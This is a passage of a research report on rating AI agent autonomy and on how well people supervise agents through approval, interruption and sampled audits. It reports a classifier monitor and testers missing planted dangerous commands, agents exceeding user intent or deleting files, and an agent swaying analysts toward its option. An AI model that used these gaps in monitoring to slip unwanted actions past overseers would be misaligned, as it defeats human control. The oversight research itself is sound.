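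Some ranges cover most of the scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was rated L1 to L4, and ChatGPT Agent L2 to L4. A regulator who wanted to attach duties to these ratings would have to decide which end of the range to use. Using the top would be cautious, but it would treat a user who approves every command the same as one who approves none. For business platforms, the index's annotators assessed the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, which tends to favour the top of the range.

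The index has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of them, about 17%. The gaps were worst in safety, evaluation and social impact, where someone setting oversight would need the most help, with 135 of 240 fields empty. They also found no documented way to stop four agents that act autonomously. They asked every developer to correct the draft but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A product's documentation may therefore be enough to estimate its level but reveal little about its safeguards.

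The index gives no measure of agreement on the levels. Every entry had a second reviewer, and the annotators settled 37 discrepancies, less than 3% of all entries, by discussion. That figure isn't comparable with Cihon and colleagues' kappa because it covers all entries, including prices and places of incorporation, and because two people are more likely to agree when one checks the other's answer than when both rate the agent from scratch. Each expert also handled particular categories of information across all 30 agents, which helps keep the ratings consistent with one another but doesn't show that a different expert would have given the same ones.

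### How a level changes after the rating

Much of the spread in the index comes from settings that users choose. In plan mode, Claude Code is most like a simple chatbot, at L1. With automatic approval on, it can plan and take many steps without asking, which puts it at L4. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but a customer can set them to start automatically and work in the background without approval.

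Developers can make similar changes in a line of code. By default, AutoGen runs an agent's code inside a container, which keeps the code from altering the computer it runs on. Cihon and colleagues found that one of the ten applications, Composio, consistently overrode that default.

New tools can also change an agent's level, so Feng and colleagues propose that developers renew an autonomy certificate after adding one. Of the 30 agents in the index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A company could use it to give an agent access to its payment system the day after an assessor rated the agent. On Cihon and colleagues' scale, adding a first tool to an agent that could only converse would raise its score for actions from lower to middle.

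Users' habits can change an agent's level even if the product stays the same. A new user may read and approve each command, then permanently allow one kind of command, then another, until the agent rarely has to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models and found that Claude Code was working autonomously for longer.

A rating is therefore useful only with a date and a list of the settings and tools it was based on. The index describes products as they were on 31 December 2025, and their developers may have changed them many times since. An organisation can record its own settings automatically and repeat the rating whenever someone changes an approval rule or adds a tool. To catch changes in habits, it would have to examine how people use the agent, for example by calculating the share of the agent's actions in the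 past month that a person approved individually.

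## Whether people can supervise as a level assumes

The middle levels of most autonomy scales rely on someone to approve, watch or take over. Feng and colleagues' L4 needs an approver and their L5 an observer, while a level 3 driving feature needs someone who can take over within seconds. If people do these jobs badly, an accurate rating can still give a false impression of how safe the arrangement is.

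Researchers have studied this problem for decades in cockpits, control rooms and cars. Direct evidence about AI agents is much newer. Most of it concerns programming agents, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells a programming agent.

### Evidence from control rooms

Automation can help people with a task but leave them less able to do it when the automation fails. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that three of them published with another colleague in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. At a higher degree, the system did more of the work at one of the four stages in Parasuraman and colleagues' model, or also took over a later stage.

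Few of the experiments had published effect sizes, so the researchers worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by people's results, and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, the formula is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs in which the more automated system had the higher result, and D is the number in which it had the lower result. Tau is 1 if results always rise with automation and −1 if they always fall.

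| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

With more automation, people generally performed better and had less to do while everything worked, but they recovered less well from a breakdown. The tau of −0.34 measures how consistently performance fell, not by how much. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and showed no effect in four.

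The trade-off was steeper in six experiments that compared systems that only analysed a situation with systems that also helped choose what to do. Average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, although the second figure appears to come from only two experiments. The researchers explained the steeper trade-off by arguing that choosing an action keeps people aware of what is going on. They found no degree of automation below which people got the benefits without recovering less well from breakdowns, and advised keeping people involved in decisions wherever a poor recovery would have serious consequences.

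On the 3GPP scale, the system starts helping to choose the remedy between levels 2 and 3. An engineer who no longer chooses remedies may struggle to do so when the software fails. This is an extrapolation, since the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments it draws on were students.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead tested licensed professional crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, where a computer system helped them run test procedures on the pressure relief system. The crews worked either manually or with one of three degrees of automation, with eight crews in each condition. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the fault no worse, and their measured awareness was higher. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers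 of complex human–machine systems". They had already argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, which would make laboratory results a poor guide to a control room.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the effect. The valve had failed, but the computer helping the crew had kept working, and more help from a working computer could easily improve how people handle a fault. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the helper itself fails or gives bad advice. They also objected that:

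- the experiment did not measure routine performance, so there was nothing to compare the failure with;
- the awareness test asked which readings were important, which an operator could know without knowing whether a valve was open;
- the crews' own ratings suggested that they felt further out of the loop as automation increased;
- eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a real difference.

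Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect remains unproven in complex workplaces. For a mobile operator, the relevant evidence depends on what has failed. The nuclear crews are the closer comparison if a base station loses power while the agent diagnosing the fault is working, and the 2014 experiments are closer if the agent itself stops working.

### Drivers taking back control

In 2017, Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people use an automated car in a driving simulator and asked them to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and typically took longer if they had been reading. They were under no time pressure, so the slowest times don't show how fast those drivers could have responded. But a designer who plans for the average driver will leave some people too little time. Some of these drivers took more than ten seconds, the point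 at which UN Regulation No. 157 lets a car begin its emergency manoeuvre.

The evidence on drivers who must supervise throughout, as at SAE's level 2, is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, because earlier findings were mixed. Some experiments had found that partial automation gave drivers an unsuitable mental workload, while others had found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some had also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on.

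An engineer who supervises a network agent usually has more than ten seconds to respond. But while a driver can look up and see the road, the engineer has to find out which settings the agent changed over the past hour, and why. Drivers' response times therefore cannot be used as time limits for supervising agents, though response times probably vary widely between engineers too.

### Approving actions in advance

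Claude Code originally asked its user before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. The usage log records the same click whether the user studied the command or never read it. Recording how long the user took would help little, because someone who waited two minutes before clicking may have been reading the command or doing something else.

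Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. People may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, so the difference could arise even if people gave both the same attention.

Planting a command that people ought to reject is a better way to test whether they are reading. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to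 reach 50 requests.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a classifier that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The full breakdown follows from Anthropic's totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only about 5% of those it missed. A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, and here the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

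The testers were not working on their own code, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. An earlier version of the classifier did somewhat worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

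Even so, the experiment is the best evidence here on approval, because it had a large sample and a known right answer. At its catch rate, approval would be a weak safeguard against a dangerous agent. The agent in the earlier customer database example caused an average loss of 120 customer-hours per change. If an engineer caught bad updates as rarely as the testers caught bad commands, that loss would fall only to about 104. Network engineers might do much better, but an operator would have to plant some bad proposals to find out.

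People also need to understand from an approval request what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including some of those 80, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain any code. These reports can't show how often approval works, because people rarely report harm they prevented.

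Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Some of the increase may come from users changing a default they never liked, since Claude Code initially required approval for each action. By August, a quarter of all interactive sessions started with approval requests switched off.

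Current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In auto mode, software gives most of the approvals that Feng and colleagues' L4 assigns to the user.

### Approving a plan or a judgement

An operator could ask people to approve fewer, larger decisions, such as the plan for a repair. People already use programming agents in a similar way. Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plans. The difficulty is that the agent usually offers its own opinion about the plan.

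In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured how far that opinion sways experts. In their randomised trial, 50 professional analysts used a coding agent to analyse data and then recommended whether to keep a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts did not know about the coin flip.

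They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The agent's preferences on the four decisions also predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This second analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. But a reviewer who would have approved the opposite plan if a coin had landed differently is not an independent check on the agent. When asked to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An auditor who asked engineers why they had approved a repair might therefore hear good reasons without learning that they came from the agent.

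An operator could reduce this influence by having the engineer write down a preferred fix before seeing the agent's. That would take too long for routine changes, but might be worthwhile for the few that could cut off a hospital. The trial did not test this precaution. Its analysts also worked on questions with no single right answer, whereas a network fault often has one.

Permissions can replace some of the supervision of actions that do not need an expert's judgement. For example, an agent without access to the billing records cannot delete them, even if its user is not watching. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) judged a request partly by its scope, and some wanted agents to stay within a particular file or folder.

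### Watching and interrupting

Users who stop approving actions may still watch the agent and step in. Anthropic's February study measured how often users interrupted Claude Code during a turn, which lasts from when it starts working until it stops. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced people interrupted around 9%. Automatic approval also rises with experience.

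Anthropic interprets this as a change in how experienced users supervise. They let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong, so they are on the loop instead of in it. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who found the agent unreliable may have quit long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

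Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself classified the reasons, and privacy limits prevented Anthropic from inspecting the underlying conversations.

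The logs also do not show when a user should have interrupted but didn't. A user who watches closely and sees nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who has left the room. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones, but it cannot see everything that customers do outside its products, where their staff might review the work later.

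How hard an agent is to supervise depends partly on how long it runs. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which most people could follow. But by January 2026, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes. Supervising a turn that long is more like control-room monitoring, and the evidence on that kind of work comes mainly from older research on automation. That research suggests people will lose track, but it doesn't show how quickly this happens with an AI agent.

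An agent can make supervision easier by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. A supervisor who relies on these questions also relies on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty, an ability that *Agents of Chaos* found lacking in its experimental agents.

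Live monitoring therefore suits actions that unfold slowly enough for someone to stop them. An engineer might notice that a series of antenna adjustments is making coverage worse and halt the rest, but could not stop a file deletion that takes half a second. An automatic alarm would save the engineer from having to watch a screen during the antenna adjustments, but it would still come too late to prevent the deletion.

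### Checking the work afterwards

Auditing an agent's actions later removes the time pressure, but someone still has to do it. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did. Reviewing the finished code can't replace an audit, because an agent could produce good code and also email a password to a stranger while writing it.

The main obstacle to supervision is the volume of work agents produce. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic uses agents far more heavily than most companies, so its figures indicate where others may be heading.

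Most organisations would have to read a sample. If an auditor reads a randomly chosen share p of an agent's actions and always recognises a bad one, the chance of finding at least one of k bad actions is approximately

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose the auditor reads a random 10% of the agent's actions. An error that the agent repeats 20 times has about an 88% chance of appearing in the sample, but an error it makes only once has a 10% chance. If the auditor recognises only half of the bad actions they read, the chances of catching these errors are about 64% and 5%. Random audits are therefore useful for finding errors the agent repeats often, but they will probably miss an error that happens once, even a disastrous one.

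Better displays can help auditors recognise errors, but may also make them overconfident when they miss one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way to present the trace, the record of what an agent did while operating a computer. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right, by 0.85 standard deviations. With so few participants, the size of both effects is very uncertain. An organisation that adopts a clearer display should still test how many errors its auditors find, because their confidence could rise even if their accuracy does not.

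The value of an audit also depends on whether anyone can still repair the damage. If an auditor finds a bad antenna setting on Monday, an engineer can reverse it, but customers will have had a weak signal all weekend. Deleted billing records may be permanently lost unless the operator kept a backup. An auditor with limited time could read every hard-to-reverse action and only a sample of the rest, but the operator would first have to sort the actions by risk.
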